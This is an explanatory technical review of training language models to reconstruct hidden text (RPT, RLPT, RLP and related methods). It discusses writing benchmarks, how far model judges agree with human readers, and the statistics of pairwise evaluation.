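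Most of the 4.5-point average gain comes from one of the 16 runs, which rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. The other 15 gained less than half a point on average. A researcher who trained only once could have happened to get the outlier and reported a gain of 66.5 points.

Shao and colleagues found that rewards with no useful information almost always failed on Llama and OLMo models, and they recommend testing new rewards on several model families. The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* adds that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect any real improvement in capability. A reconstruction reward is noisy but at least loosely related to quality, so it could substantially raise a Qwen model's mathematics score without teaching it anything. This is a concern for any reconstruction result obtained only on Qwen models. Li, Chang and colleagues used only Qwen2.5 models to compare scorers, but it is less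 of a concern for their comparison than for most because they tried several rewards on the same model and some lowered the ratings.

All of these experiments measured mathematics, and random rewards might not improve essays. But training could accidentally bring out many behaviors that a raw pretrained model already has, such as answering a request instead of continuing it like a web page. Starting from a model that already follows instructions would reduce that problem. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found only marginal gains when they applied the same training to the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

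### Current writing benchmarks

WritingBench has the widest range of tasks. Its 1,239 requests cover 100 subdomains, from legal opinions to novel continuations, and many come with source material. For each request, a language model writes five criteria, and a judge scores the output from 1 to 10 on each. The benchmark therefore measures how well a text meets the specific request. It is less suited to testing whether a long story holds together, because the judge's input is capped at 2,048 tokens, according to the paper. The judge is also a fine-tuned Qwen model, which is a concern when the policy is a Qwen model too.

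EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3 focuses on fiction. According to Codesota's *EQ-Bench Creative Writing Benchmark v3*, each model writes three pieces for each of 32 prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet grades them against a rubric, then compares pieces from different models in pairs. A chess-style rating system turns the results into a ranking. The prompts target language models' weaknesses, such as humor and romance. This makes the benchmark good at separating strong models, but 32 prompts is a small sample for detecting a modest improvement.

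Longer tests are valuable because most creative-writing evaluations use short outputs, as *AutoFiction* points out. EQ-Bench has a separate leaderboard for long-form writing. The *AutoFiction* project has published 41 book-length AI novels and collects reviews, comments on individual paragraphs, and data on how long people keep reading.

Arena-Hard takes difficult requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers, and has a model judge compare each answer with a baseline model's. A later version added creative-writing prompts. For the original version, LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reported 89.1% agreement with the Arena's ranking of 20 leading models. That ranking reflects crowd votes on general requests, not expert opinions of prose. Results also depend heavily on the judge. On the Arena-Hard leaderboard in May 2026, Gemini-2.5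 won 79.0% of comparisons under one judge and 49.1% under another, which moved it from second place to eighth.

Having experts compare texts in pairs is slower and measures what a careful reader prefers. Gurung and Lapata's readers judged chapters this way. Surge AI, which runs a leaderboard judged by creative writers, argues that crowd voters often spend only a few seconds on each pair and miss continuity errors. In one example, a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair. Surge AI has a commercial interest in human evaluation, but its criticism is plausible.

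These methods work best together. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to train a long-form writing model, combined three: WritingBench, pairwise comparisons against six baselines on 100 instructions, and 200 requests from real users. GPT-4.1 compared the outputs for the user requests, and people then checked its judgments.

### How far model judges agree with readers

How often a judge agrees with people depends heavily on what it is asked to assess and how. Wu, Mei and colleagues had five trained annotators with backgrounds in linguistics compare pairs of answers to 300 WritingBench requests. The benchmark's own judge agreed with the annotators 83% of the time. ChatGPT agreed with them 79% of the time when it used criteria written for each request, but only 40% of the time when it used fixed criteria for each domain.

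Model judges agree less with people about creative quality. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compared a model judge with human reviewers on 30 blinded pairs. They agreed on which text followed the instructions better in 63.3% of pairs, and on which was better written in 40.0%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is zero at chance level, was 0.544 for instructions and 0.078 for writing. The judge was fairly consistent about writing quality when the researchers swapped the order of the texts, so its preferences were stable but differed from the reviewers'. With only 30 pairs, the true agreement on writing could be anywhere from about 25% to 58%. Each pair had only one reviewer, so some of the gap may reflect disagreement among people.

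Judges did better on research proposals. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) found that, excluding ties, they agreed with human annotators about 77% of the time on likely impact and 72% on originality. But proposals are easier to compare point by point than stories. RAND finds that existing judge methods can disagree with experts, particularly in specialized scientific fields.

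Agreement among model judges isn't enough to validate them, because they could share a bias toward the same polished prose. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), pairs of model judges gave the same overall preference about 77% of the time after a single reading. Experts and crowds also differ in what they prefer. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) reports that a model judge's novelty scores predicted the preferences of both experts and crowds, but its scores for whether expressions made sense in context predicted only the crowd's. An experiment about judgment and taste therefore needs some expert readers, and researchers should check their model judge against those readers on the same kind of task.

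### Variety and memorized text

Readers who compare outputs in pairs can miss repetition across a model's outputs. A policy could win most comparisons by writing a version of the same excellent story about a lighthouse keeper for every prompt. Researchers therefore need several samples per prompt from each model, at the same sampling settings.

Counting repeated phrases across samples catches near-copies. Average embedding similarity can catch paraphrases. Neither reliably detects ten stories that have the same plot in different settings, so somebody should also sort the samples by their central idea. Suppose ten samples from the starting model fall into four plots, with 4, 3, 2 and 1 stories each. A standard measure, the effective number of plots, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares:

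1 / (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 3.3

If the trained policy's stories split into groups of 8, 1 and 1, the figure is 1.5. The policy has lost more than half its variety, even if every story is better.

More varied writing isn't necessarily better, and automatic measures of originality can miss differences that readers notice easily. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), 18 trained annotators judged the human story more creative than the AI story in 88 of 100 pairs, but the two groups' scores on an embedding-based creativity index overlapped heavily.

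Researchers also need to check whether the starting model has memorized text from the test or the training documents. Wu, Zhang and colleagues' method, which works for both, gives the model the first 60% of a passage and measures how much of the rest it reproduces. If the model can reproduce a novel, the reconstruction reward reinforces recall, and reasoning about the characters adds little. This check may miss a plot that the model has memorized only in outline, so recent or unpublished documents are safer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's completion rate fell from 54.6% to zero on a mathematics benchmark released in May 2025. A program can also search the model's essays and stories for long runs of words that occur in the training documents.

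### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose readers prefer the trained policy in 15 of 20 comparisons. The observed win rate p is 0.75 and the number of comparisons n is 20. A common 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. This gives (0.846 ± 0.213) / 1.192, or roughly 53% to 89%. The policy is probably better than its rival, but the result is compatible with a trivial advantage and with an overwhelming one.

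A realistic improvement might give the new policy a true win rate of 60% against the old one. With only 20 comparisons, a standard two-sided test at the 5% level requires at least 15 wins to detect an improvement, and the new policy would get that many about 13% of the time. Fifteen wins is an observed win rate of 75%, so small studies that find an effect will exaggerate it.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference p, an experiment needs approximately

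n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

comparisons. For 60%, that is (0.980 + 0.412)² / 0.01, or about 194.

| True preference | Comparisons for an 80% chance of detection | For a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 1,047 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 70% | 47 | 62 |

These figures assume independent comparisons. Five readers who judge the same pair tend to agree because they are reading the same two texts. If their judgments have a correlation of 0.3, the required number of comparisons grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, from 194 to about 427. Adding prompts is usually better than adding readers to each prompt.

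A noisy model judge also makes the measured effect smaller. If it agrees with readers 72% of the time and errs at random, a true preference of 60% shows up as 54.4% (0.72 × 0.6 + 0.28 × 0.4). Distinguishing that from 50% takes about 1,000 comparisons, which a model judge can make cheaply. But if the judge consistently favors something that readers don't, more comparisons will reduce the random error without reducing the bias.

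To show that the reward itself caused an improvement, researchers have to train several copies of both the reconstruction policy and the controls, using different random seeds. Even 1,000 comparisons between two models show only how those two differ, and Mao and colleagues' lucky run would have passed any such test.

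## Predicting the next token or sentence of ordinary text

Three methods from 2025 with easily confused names have a model reason before predicting a piece of ordinary text. RPT (reinforcement pre-training) is the next-token method from Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research. RLPT (reinforcement learning on pre-training data) is the sentence method from Li and colleagues at Tencent. RLP (reinforcement learning pre-training) is the likelihood method from Hatamizadeh and colleagues at NVIDIA.

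| | RPT | RLPT | RLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy predicts | The next token | The next sentence, or a missing one | The next token |
| Reward | 1 for an exact match, otherwise 0 | 1 if a semantic judge accepts the sentence, otherwise 0 | Gain in log-likelihood from thinking first |
| Training text | Competition mathematics | Web text, papers and curated mathematics questions | Several collections, from mathematics to web pages |
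| Starting model | A 14B reasoning model | Base models of 3B to 8B, after some SFT | Base models of 1.7B to 14B |

All three methods raised exam scores, but the experiments didn't test whether they also make a model better at writing or giving advice.

### The 2024 precursor

*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) is based on the observation that most text leaves reasoning out. For example, a proof skips steps, and a line of dialogue depends on what the speaker believes. A model that fills in the missing reasoning should predict the text better, so the method rewards reasoning that improves prediction.

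At every position in a passage, their model (Mistral 7B) writes a short hidden thought. It then predicts the next few tokens with and without the thought, and a small added network decides how much weight each prediction gets. The reward for a thought is

reward = log p − log p̄

where p is the probability of the real next few tokens after this thought, and p̄ is the average probability across all the thoughts sampled at that position. If two thoughts give probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05, the average is 0.125 and the rewards are +0.47 and −0.92. Zelikman and colleagues found training more stable when they ignored negative rewards, so only the better thought would have any effect. They also kept the ordinary next-token loss.

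Training on technical web pages raised the model's score from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, though it had not trained on either benchmark. Training on more varied web text raised the scores less, to 8.1% and 42.6%. Longer thoughts led to larger gains, but in several runs the scores declined later in training.

Thinking barely improved the prediction of the average token. It helped mainly with difficult tokens, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. Zelikman and colleagues suspect that extra thought does little to help predict most online text. This is some evidence against the idea that ordinary prose teaches reasoning, although an easily predicted token may still be part of a sentence that was hard to think of.

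Some of the useful thoughts were also just rough drafts of the continuation. In one passage about proofs, the part that tends to be "trickiest for students" in the real text was "the more difficult" in the most helpful thought. Dong and colleagues criticize this kind of reward because a model can get it by repeating the target token inside the thought. The model can't see the target, so it still has to guess correctly, but it doesn't have to reason.

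### RPT: guessing one token

RPT scores only the final guess. Dong and colleagues started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that already writes long chains of thought, and trained it on OmniMATH, a collection of 4,428 competition problems with solutions. Many tokens in a solution are obvious, so they first ran a smaller model over the text and discarded the positions where it predicted the next token with high confidence.

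At each remaining position, a guess earns a reward of 1 if it matches the beginning of the real continuation byte for byte and stops where a token ends. If the text continues "size and decreases", both "size" and "size and" earn 1. The longer guess gets no extra credit, so the policy has no incentive to predict further ahead than it must.

Dong and colleagues tested prediction on 200 held-out OmniMATH samples:

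| Next-token accuracy (%) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, predicting directly | 41.60 | 29.46 | 20.43 |
| Starting model, reasoning first | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| RPT model, reasoning first | 45.11 | 33.56 | 23.75 |

Before training, the model almost always failed when it had to reason about the next token, though it did fairly well when it predicted the token directly. The prompt was part of the problem. In a separate comparison of seven prompts, the starting model's accuracy ranged from 3.0% to 6.0%, and the main experiments used the lowest-scoring one. RPT added 22 points on hard tokens, but about 19 of them only brought reasoning up to the level of direct prediction, and the remaining 3.3 are the benefit of thinking first.

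The exam results are more relevant to transfer. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many academic and professional subjects, the RPT model scored 71.1% and the starting model scored 68.9%. On SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, they scored 39.0% and 36.1%. Both models reasoned before answering. Since the training text was all mathematics, gains in other subjects would suggest that the model learned something more general.

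The subject scores offer some support for this. On MMLU-Pro, mathematics rose from 86.0% to 91.5%, but business rose more, from 65.5% to 72.0%, and health rose from 70.0% to 74.0%. Philosophy gained one point and economics lost three. On SuperGPQA, education rose from 32.0% to 41.5%, management fell from 39.5% to 36.0%, and literature and arts barely changed. Nearly all of these scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions per subject, so a change of three or four points could easily be chance.

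Dong and colleagues describe RPT as a route to "general-purpose" reinforcement learning, because any text could supply the tasks. Their experiments use only one collection of mathematical text and start from a model that could already reason. They acknowledge both limitations.

### The damaged control

Dong and colleagues ran a control on the same text, which many studies in this area don't do. They trained the starting model on OmniMATH with ordinary next-token prediction, then tested it on 200 reasoning questions with checkable answers. They also gave every model a short round of training with verifiable rewards and tested each one again.

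| Accuracy (%) | Before verifiable-reward training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.2 | 52.7 |
| Next-token training on OmniMATH | 10.7 | 13.0 |
| RPT on OmniMATH | 56.3 | 58.3 |

Next-token training made the model much worse, probably because it taught the model to imitate the terse style of published competition solutions. The starting model depends on long reasoning with false starts. RPT uses the solutions only to check guesses, so the model could keep its own way of reasoning.

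This rules out mere exposure to OmniMATH as the cause of the improvement. But the control had lost four-fifths of its accuracy, so it was easy to beat. Compared with the starting model, RPT gained 5.1 points, or about ten questions out of 200. The later training added 2.0 points to the RPT model and 1.5 to the starting model, so RPT mainly raised the model's starting accuracy and didn't make the later training much more effective.

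The most informative missing control is training on the same 4,428 problems with verifiable rewards. If checking final answers worked as well as checking tokens, there would be no reason to reconstruct the text, at least for this corpus. A random-reward run would also be useful, because the starting model comes from the Qwen family, in which even random rewards have raised mathematics scores. Dong and colleagues tried three other versions of their reward, including one that gives partial credit for wrong guesses, and found generally comparable performance. That could mean the method is robust, or that the details of the reward matter less than the practice of reasoning.

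The reasoning seems to partly fit both hypotheses about what reconstruction teaches. In one example, the text explains the formulas for a vector's magnitude and breaks off after "go over some". The policy's reasoning covers the candidates "examples", "steps" and "methods", what educational materials usually do at this point, the document's markdown headers, and whether the next token begins with a space. Working out where an explanation is going could be useful elsewhere, unlike knowing that the next token begins with a space.

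### RLPT: guessing a sentence

A sentence states a claim or describes an event, so predicting one is closer to open-ended work than predicting a token. Li and colleagues collected text from sources such as Wikipedia, arXiv and online conversations. They removed duplicates, personal information and anything that overlapped with their tests, then split the remaining text into sentences and dropped the very short ones. Because pretrained models don't reliably follow prompts, they first trained each model with SFT for three passes over instruction-following data.

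Training alternates between predicting the next sentence and filling in a missing one. For the second task, the policy's input also includes the sentence after the gap.

At first, the semantic judge accepted a prediction only if it had the same meaning as the real sentence. This worked badly because sentences contain very different amounts of information. In mathematical text, one sentence might contain a single formula and another the whole solution to a subproblem. The policy often wrote two or three sentences' worth of correct material, and the judge rejected it because it covered more than the real sentence.

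Li and colleagues therefore gave the judge several of the sentences that came next and told it to accept any prediction that matched the beginning of that passage in meaning. Training became more stable, responses grew longer, and accuracy on validation math problems improved. The improvement came from giving predictions more freedom in where they stopped, though their content still had to match the author's.

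The table gives scores after the initial SFT and then after RLPT. KOR-Bench consists of reasoning problems designed to depend little on prior knowledge.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 34.7 → 36.2 | 59.7 → 64.8 | 64.9 → 68.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 16.7 → 28.3 | 31.3 → 39.4 | 45.5 → 47.5 |
| SuperGPQA | 15.8 → 19.2 | 32.3 → 34.3 | 37.8 → 40.1 |
| KOR-Bench | 39.1 → 39.4 | 50.7 → 56.7 | 55.1 → 55.7 |

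The Llama results matter because many training tricks work only on Qwen models. The Llama model's 11.6-point gain on GPQA-Diamond is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because guessing among the four options would score 25%. The model began well below that, presumably because many of its answers were unusable, and ended barely above it. Its score on the older MMLU exam stayed at 59.4%. GPQA-Diamond also has only 198 questions, so the 4B Qwen model's gain amounts to 16 questions and the 8B model's to four.

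The table compares each model only with itself before RLPT, so we can't tell whether ordinary next-token training or SFT on the same documents would have done as well. The 4B model's gain on KOR-Bench is hard to attribute to memorized facts, but the other two models hardly improved on that benchmark.

For mathematics, Li and colleagues did compare RLPT with verifiable-reward training, using the 4B model and averaging over 64 attempts per problem:

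| Accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 20.6 | 21.9 | 83.6 |
| RLPT | 27.2 | 27.2 | 87.4 |
| Verifiable rewards | 27.6 | 27.7 | 89.1 |
| RLPT, then verifiable rewards | 29.9 | 29.0 | 90.6 |

On the two AIME competitions, RLPT came within half a point of training with an answer key. It is unclear how much of this result came from unlabeled web text, because the training mix also included curated question-and-answer data for mathematics, taken from a collection that Tencent uses late in pretraining. When the next sentence of such a document is the answer to the question, predicting it is almost the same task as ordinary verifiable-reward training. Li and colleagues don't separate the effect of this data from that of the web text. The combined run's advantage is also hard to interpret, because that model had two stages of reinforcement learning and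 the models it was compared with had one.

The abstract of Li and colleagues' later conference version puts more emphasis on learning efficiently from limited data and on avoiding the forgetting that next-token training can cause. Dong and colleagues' control collapsed, which is an extreme case of this forgetting.

### RLP: rewarding a useful thought

RLP goes back to the likelihood reward of Quiet-STaR, with longer thoughts and a different baseline. For a thought c, written after the preceding text, the reward is

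r(c) = log p(real token | preceding text, c) − log p̄(real token | preceding text)

where p is the current model and p̄ is the slowly updated copy that predicts without thinking. Suppose the copy gives "burned" a probability of 0.01. A thought that raises this to 0.1 earns log(0.1/0.01) = 2.30, and a thought that lowers it to 0.002 earns −1.61.

After each update, each weight in the copy becomes 99.9% of its old value plus 0.1% of the current model's value. Hatamizadeh and colleagues chose this because the improving model would move too far from a frozen copy for the comparison to be useful, while an up-to-date copy would push the reward toward zero. They pick one random token per document and sample 16 thoughts for it, each up to 2,048 tokens long.

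As with GRPO, the update depends on how a thought compares with the others in its group. If all the thoughts make the prediction worse, the least harmful one still becomes more likely. Hatamizadeh and colleagues show that this raises the expected reward, because it moves probability from worse thoughts to less harmful ones.

RLP and RPT both predict tokens, but they encourage different behavior when a text could continue in several ways. *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) describes this ambiguity as inherent in next-token prediction. Suppose that in scenes of a certain kind, 60% of authors have the heroine burn the letter and 40% have her hide it. Under RPT's exact-match reward, a policy that always guesses "burned" earns 0.6 on average, while one that guesses in proportion to the authors' choices earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so RPT favors the most common continuation.

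RLP's reward depends on the expected log-probability of the real token. If human texts continue with "burned" 60% of the time and "hid" 40% of the time, a model that puts 99% on "burned" and 1% on "hid" scores 0.6 × log 0.99 + 0.4 × log 0.01 = −1.85. A model that gives them 60% and 40% scores −0.67, the best possible score. RLP therefore favors predictions that are as varied as the human texts, which should be less of a threat to originality. Neither reward depends on which choice makes the better story.

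### How much of RLP's gain is new ability

RLP has the best controls of the three. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with RLP on 170 million tokens and compared the result with ordinary next-token training on the same dataset. The starting model averaged 34.19 on mathematics and science benchmarks. It averaged 35.01 after next-token training on the same number of tokens, and 43.36 after RLP.

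That first control was rather weak. It used batches of 6 million tokens, which works out at only about 28 updates, and RLP made 200. A second control is more convincing. It matched RLP's total computation by training on about 6 billion tokens, 35 times as many, and reached 38.04. RLP still led by 5.3 points. (Another passage gives the lead as 7.76 points, but that figure comes from comparing RLP with a control trained on a different collection.)

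RLP also beat RPT when Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained the 1.7B model with each. RLP averaged 43.35 and RPT 41.69 with equal input text, and 42.86 and 35.68 with equal computation. Rewarding a thought for how much it helped seems to teach exam skills better than rewarding it for a correct guess, at least for a small model with no prior reasoning training.

The advantage shrank after ordinary post-training, which here meant SFT on worked reasoning followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in mathematics. The 12B experiment in the next table applied RLP to a nearly finished checkpoint of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2. The control was the same model after the rest of its normal pretraining, so it had trained on more text than the RLP model.

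| Overall average | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, next-token control | 30.85 | 39.90 |
| 1.7B, RLP | 36.03 | 42.51 |
| 12B, next-token control | 42.81 | 65.31 |
| 12B, RLP | 61.32 | 68.09 |

Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe the gains as compounding with post-training. Both models kept improving, but the 1.7B model's lead halved, from 5.2 points to 2.6, and the 12B model's lead fell from 18.5 to 2.8. On one summary measure, the average of four sampled runs on the science benchmarks, the 12B RLP model finished behind its control, with 64.83 against 66.86. That measure is odd, though, because the control scored 73.21 on MMLU-Pro when averaged over four runs and 61.78 when it always chose its most likely token, a gap that chance alone is unlikely to explain.

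The 12B model's MMLU score rose from 54.1 to 78.8 after 250 million tokens of RLP. It can't have learned that much history, law and biology in so little training, so it must have become better at using what it already knew. Standard post-training raised the control's score to 73.6. Most likely, RLP taught both models to think before answering, which post-training also teaches, and only the few points of RLP's advantage that remain after post-training might reflect something post-training doesn't provide.

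Results from different training texts are consistent with this. The 1.7B model scored 41.43 after training on competition mathematics, 41.71 after academic papers and 42.13 after web pages. Hatamizadeh and colleagues interpret these scores as evidence that RLP finds a reasoning signal in any text. (They call the web collection non-reasoning text in one place but describe it elsewhere as question-and-answer pairs from web pages.) When they trained only on science, the model's mathematics average rose from 35.96 to 49.17, slightly above the 48.23 it reached after training only on mathematics.

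That is transfer from one domain to another. The general-skill hypothesis predicts it, and it would be surprising if the policy had learned only what science documents tend to contain. But a habit such as reasoning at length would also carry over, and the length of thoughts had a large effect. With a limit of 64 tokens, the overall average was 11.50, far below the untrained model's 34.03, and with 2,048 tokens it was 42.17. No run used a random or format-only reward with equally long thoughts, so it is unclear how much came from learning which thoughts help and how much from learning to write long ones.

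The test closest to ordinary prose used Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The 1.7B model's perplexity on it fell from 5.83 to 4.48. The reward trains the model to predict text better, so the drop is little evidence that the model could write a better article.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues also read 50 randomly chosen thoughts and found them grammatical and relevant. Their published example comes from a news item about a school ornament competition, which breaks off after "The four winning classes will". The thought describes the passage as contest logistics, predicts a detail such as what the winners receive, and includes a reminder to "Maintain the neutral news tone". An editor might think similarly, but almost everything in the thought concerns how such articles usually go, so it would not help a writer who wanted to do something unusual with the story.

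### What the tests leave out

The RPT, RLP and original RLPT experiments evaluated models on prediction accuracy, perplexity and questions with fixed answers. None of them had the models write stories, essays, plans or advice and judged the results. Even RLP's post-training used reasoning problems and mathematics, so it didn't produce a model whose conversation or prose could be compared with an ordinary assistant's, and exam gains are weak evidence of how such a comparison would turn out.

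The training text was usually close to the tests as well. RPT learned from competition mathematics, RLPT's mix included curated mathematics questions, and several of RLP's collections were built for reasoning. *PretrainZero* (2025) instead trains base models directly on Wikipedia, without question-and-answer data, initial SFT or a learned reward model. Under those conditions, the basic method of predicting hidden text failed to produce good chains of thought. Wikipedia offered too little to reason about per token, and noisy or incorrect tokens often made training collapse.

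*PretrainZero* addresses this problem by training the policy to choose which parts of a passage are worth predicting, as well as to predict them. Qwen3-4B-Base trained this way gained 8.43 points on MMLU-Pro and 10.60 on an average of mathematics benchmarks. So training on plain encyclopedia text can improve exam results, but apparently only if something selects the informative parts. RPT selects them more crudely, by filtering for difficult tokens. RLP works without a filter, perhaps because a reward that measures small improvements still gives some signal where a right-or-wrong reward gives none.

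Other follow-ups change the model or the reward. *LoopRPT* (2026) adapts RPT to looped language models, which pass their internal state through the same layers several times instead of writing out their reasoning. *LoopRPT* still uses the withheld text as the correct answer.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) drops that requirement. The policy continues a document, and a stronger model judges several candidates for quality, safety and factual accuracy. The candidates include the policy's own attempts, the original continuation and the stronger model's rewrite of it. Early in training, the policy learns mostly from the original and the rewrite, and later its own best attempts earn the rewards. A version of the story in which the letter ends up in the piano could win if the judge preferred it to the author's. The drawbacks are that the reward depends on the judge's taste and the method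 needs a stronger model.

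## How many training tasks a text corpus can supply

Predicting ordinary text is attractive partly because there is so much of it. *Webscale-RL* (Cen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts pretraining corpora at more than a trillion tokens and existing reinforcement-learning datasets at fewer than 10 billion. A program could hide the text at almost any position in those corpora and train a policy to recover it, and Lu and colleagues describe the supply of such tasks as "unlimited". That is roughly right for short questions with one answer, but much less so for tasks that need judgment or taste, because the usual ways of selecting good tasks remove most of these.

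### When a hidden passage is worth predicting

A hidden passage is useful for training only if its rollouts earn different rewards, the context contains enough information to infer the answer, and the policy has not memorized the passage. GRPO provides no training signal when all the rollouts earn the same reward.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts has mixed rewards with probability

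1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With 8 attempts, this is 99% when p is 50%, 34% when p is 5%, and 8% when p is either 1% or 99%.

Three invented passages show how the conditions interact. The hidden part is in brackets.

A task can ask the model to fill in a step of a proof, such as the bracketed expression in "Let n = 2k + 1. Then n² − 1 = [4k(k + 1)]. One of k and k + 1 is even, so 8 divides n² − 1." The context determines the answer, and a checker can accept equivalent forms of it. This is a good task for a weak model. A strong model will get it right in all 8 attempts and learn nothing, and it may also have memorized the proof from textbooks.

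The hidden text might be a date, as in "The town council approved the new bridge in [1887]." If 20 years are equally plausible, each guess has a 5% chance of being right, so about a third of groups of 8 guesses will contain a correct one. When exactly one guess in a group is right, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and reinforces all the reasoning before it, though that reasoning was no better than the rest. Over many dates these updates should mostly cancel out, but they add noise and waste compute. If the passage also includes the fact that the council acted four years after the flood of 1883, the date is easy to infer. A policy that has memorized the town's history can get the date right without that clue, and training will then mostly reinforce its recall.

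Suppose the policy must reconstruct the bracketed metaphor in "The silence after the call was [a coat she could not take off]." Eight attempts might produce eight good metaphors, and a semantic judge would reject them all because their meanings differ from the original's. The task becomes easier if the policy can also see the next sentence, "By spring she had stopped noticing its weight." But then the policy is inferring what is heavy and wearable, which is a different skill from thinking of a good image.

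A likelihood reward avoids most ties, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues say their version can train on the full stream of documents. But a likelihood reward can't supply missing information. For the unexplained date, the highest reward would go to whichever chain of thought happened to favor the 1880s.

### How researchers select tasks

The filter that Dong and colleagues use to discard obvious tokens relies on entropy, the spread of a model's predictions:

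H = −Σ p log p

The filter computes entropy over the 16 tokens to which a 1.5-billion-parameter proxy model assigns the highest probabilities. If the proxy gives one token 98% and another 2%, the entropy is about 0.1, and the filter discards the position as too easy. If the proxy gives all 16 tokens equal probability, the entropy is 2.77, the maximum.

The filter takes little compute, but it can't distinguish a difficult inference from a fact that the context doesn't contain. The unexplained date would score near the maximum. This may not matter much in competition mathematics, where a reader can work out many of the uncertain tokens, but it matters a great deal in an encyclopedia. When *PretrainZero* applied the method to Wikipedia, choosing from the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, training collapsed, and every group ended up with rewards that were all 0 or all 1. Choosing positions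 at random worked better.

Useful tasks were probably scarce at the start of RPT too, even though its corpus was mathematical. The untrained model got 3.0% of its guesses right, and it made at least one correct guess in 8 attempts at only 8.5% of positions. That share would have been about 22% if all positions had been equally hard, so the correct guesses were concentrated in a minority of positions. If the training positions resembled the tested ones, at most 8.5% of groups could have had mixed rewards, or about 22 of the 256 prompts in the first training step.

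Predicting whole sentences gives fewer tasks per document, but at 20 tokens per sentence, a trillion-token corpus would contain 50 billion sentences. Li and colleagues split text into sentences with NLTK, a standard language-processing toolkit. They also tried having a language model extract reasoning steps, but saw no clear improvement.

They also removed near-duplicates with MinHash, which summarizes each document as a short list of hashes to find similar documents without comparing every pair in full. Otherwise, a thousand copies of one press release would count as a thousand different tasks. Decontamination removes text that overlaps with the evaluation benchmarks, which slightly reduces the supply of tasks but makes the results more trustworthy.

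Neither step detects what the policy memorized during pretraining. This could be a serious limit, because most of the text that is easiest to collect was already in the model's pretraining data. *PretrainZero* gives some reason for optimism, since its base models had already trained on Wikipedia and still improved. Models don't memorize most of their training text word for word, but they are most likely to memorize famous, widely quoted passages, so some of the best prose in a corpus may be the least useful for this kind of training.

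### The cost of using the supply

RPT's main run had 1,000 steps, each with 256 prompts and 8 rollouts per prompt:

- 1,000 × 256 × 8 = 2,048,000 reasoning traces
- 1,000 × 256 = 256,000 token positions

The run therefore scored predictions for at most 256,000 tokens of text, about the length of two novels. That is an average of 58 tokens for each of the 4,428 problems in the corpus. Traces could be up to 8,192 tokens long. If they averaged 1,000, the policy wrote about 2 billion tokens, or 8,000 for each token it tried to predict.

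These figures leave out the extra samples drawn from step 500 onward, when Dong and colleagues used dynamic sampling. This method discards groups with identical rewards and replaces them with groups from new prompts. If half the groups were usable, each of those steps would have needed 512 prompts, and the whole run would have used about 384,000 positions and 3.1 million traces.

An ordinary pretraining run on a trillion tokens covers about 3.9 million times as many positions as RPT did. Covering the same corpus with RPT would take 8 trillion traces. A developer would run out of compute long before running out of positions, so the choice of positions matters much more than the number available.

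### Making documents checkable

Three projects use a language model to find or build better tasks.

| | Golden Goose | Webscale-RL | PretrainZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the missing passage from a list | Answer a short question | Fill in a hidden word or phrase |
| Who makes the task | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | The policy |
| Number of tasks | 700,000, plus 180,000 in cybersecurity | 1.2 million | Up to 512,000 in one run |
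| Domains | Mathematics, code, science and cybersecurity | More than nine, including commerce and lifestyle | Wikipedia |
| Tests of open-ended work | None | None | None |

Lu and colleagues built Golden Goose from material that verifiable-reward datasets usually leave out: forum solutions to olympiad problems, answers from university textbooks, and programming problems without test cases. GPT-5 writes wrong options that resemble the hidden steps in style and length. For messy web pages, it first extracts or summarizes a useful passage.

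Another version had the policy write the missing steps and used a judge to compare them with the original. On the mathematics tasks, more than 83% of these gaps gave no reward in any of 16 attempts, largely because the policy solved the whole problem from scratch instead of filling the gap. Multiple choice with three options was too easy, because the policy could eliminate the flawed options. With nine options, over 70% of tasks gave a reward on some attempts but not others.

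Mixed rewards are easy to get, however. A policy that picked at random from nine options would produce mixed rewards in about 85% of groups of 16. The share of groups with mixed rewards shows that most tasks were neither trivial nor hopeless, but benchmark results are needed to tell whether the policy learned anything from them.

Cen and colleagues started with about a million documents and removed uninformative pages and fragments. GPT-4.1 then wrote questions about the rest from the viewpoints of up to three kinds of reader, such as a patient, a medical expert and a health journalist. A smaller model checked that the document supported each answer and that the question didn't give the answer away. This produced about 1.2 questions per starting document. At that rate, FineWeb-Edu, a public web collection of more than 3 billion documents, would yield over 3.6 billion questions. But the policy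 never sees the document, so a question like "When did the council approve the bridge?" tests recall unless it includes the clues needed to work out the answer.

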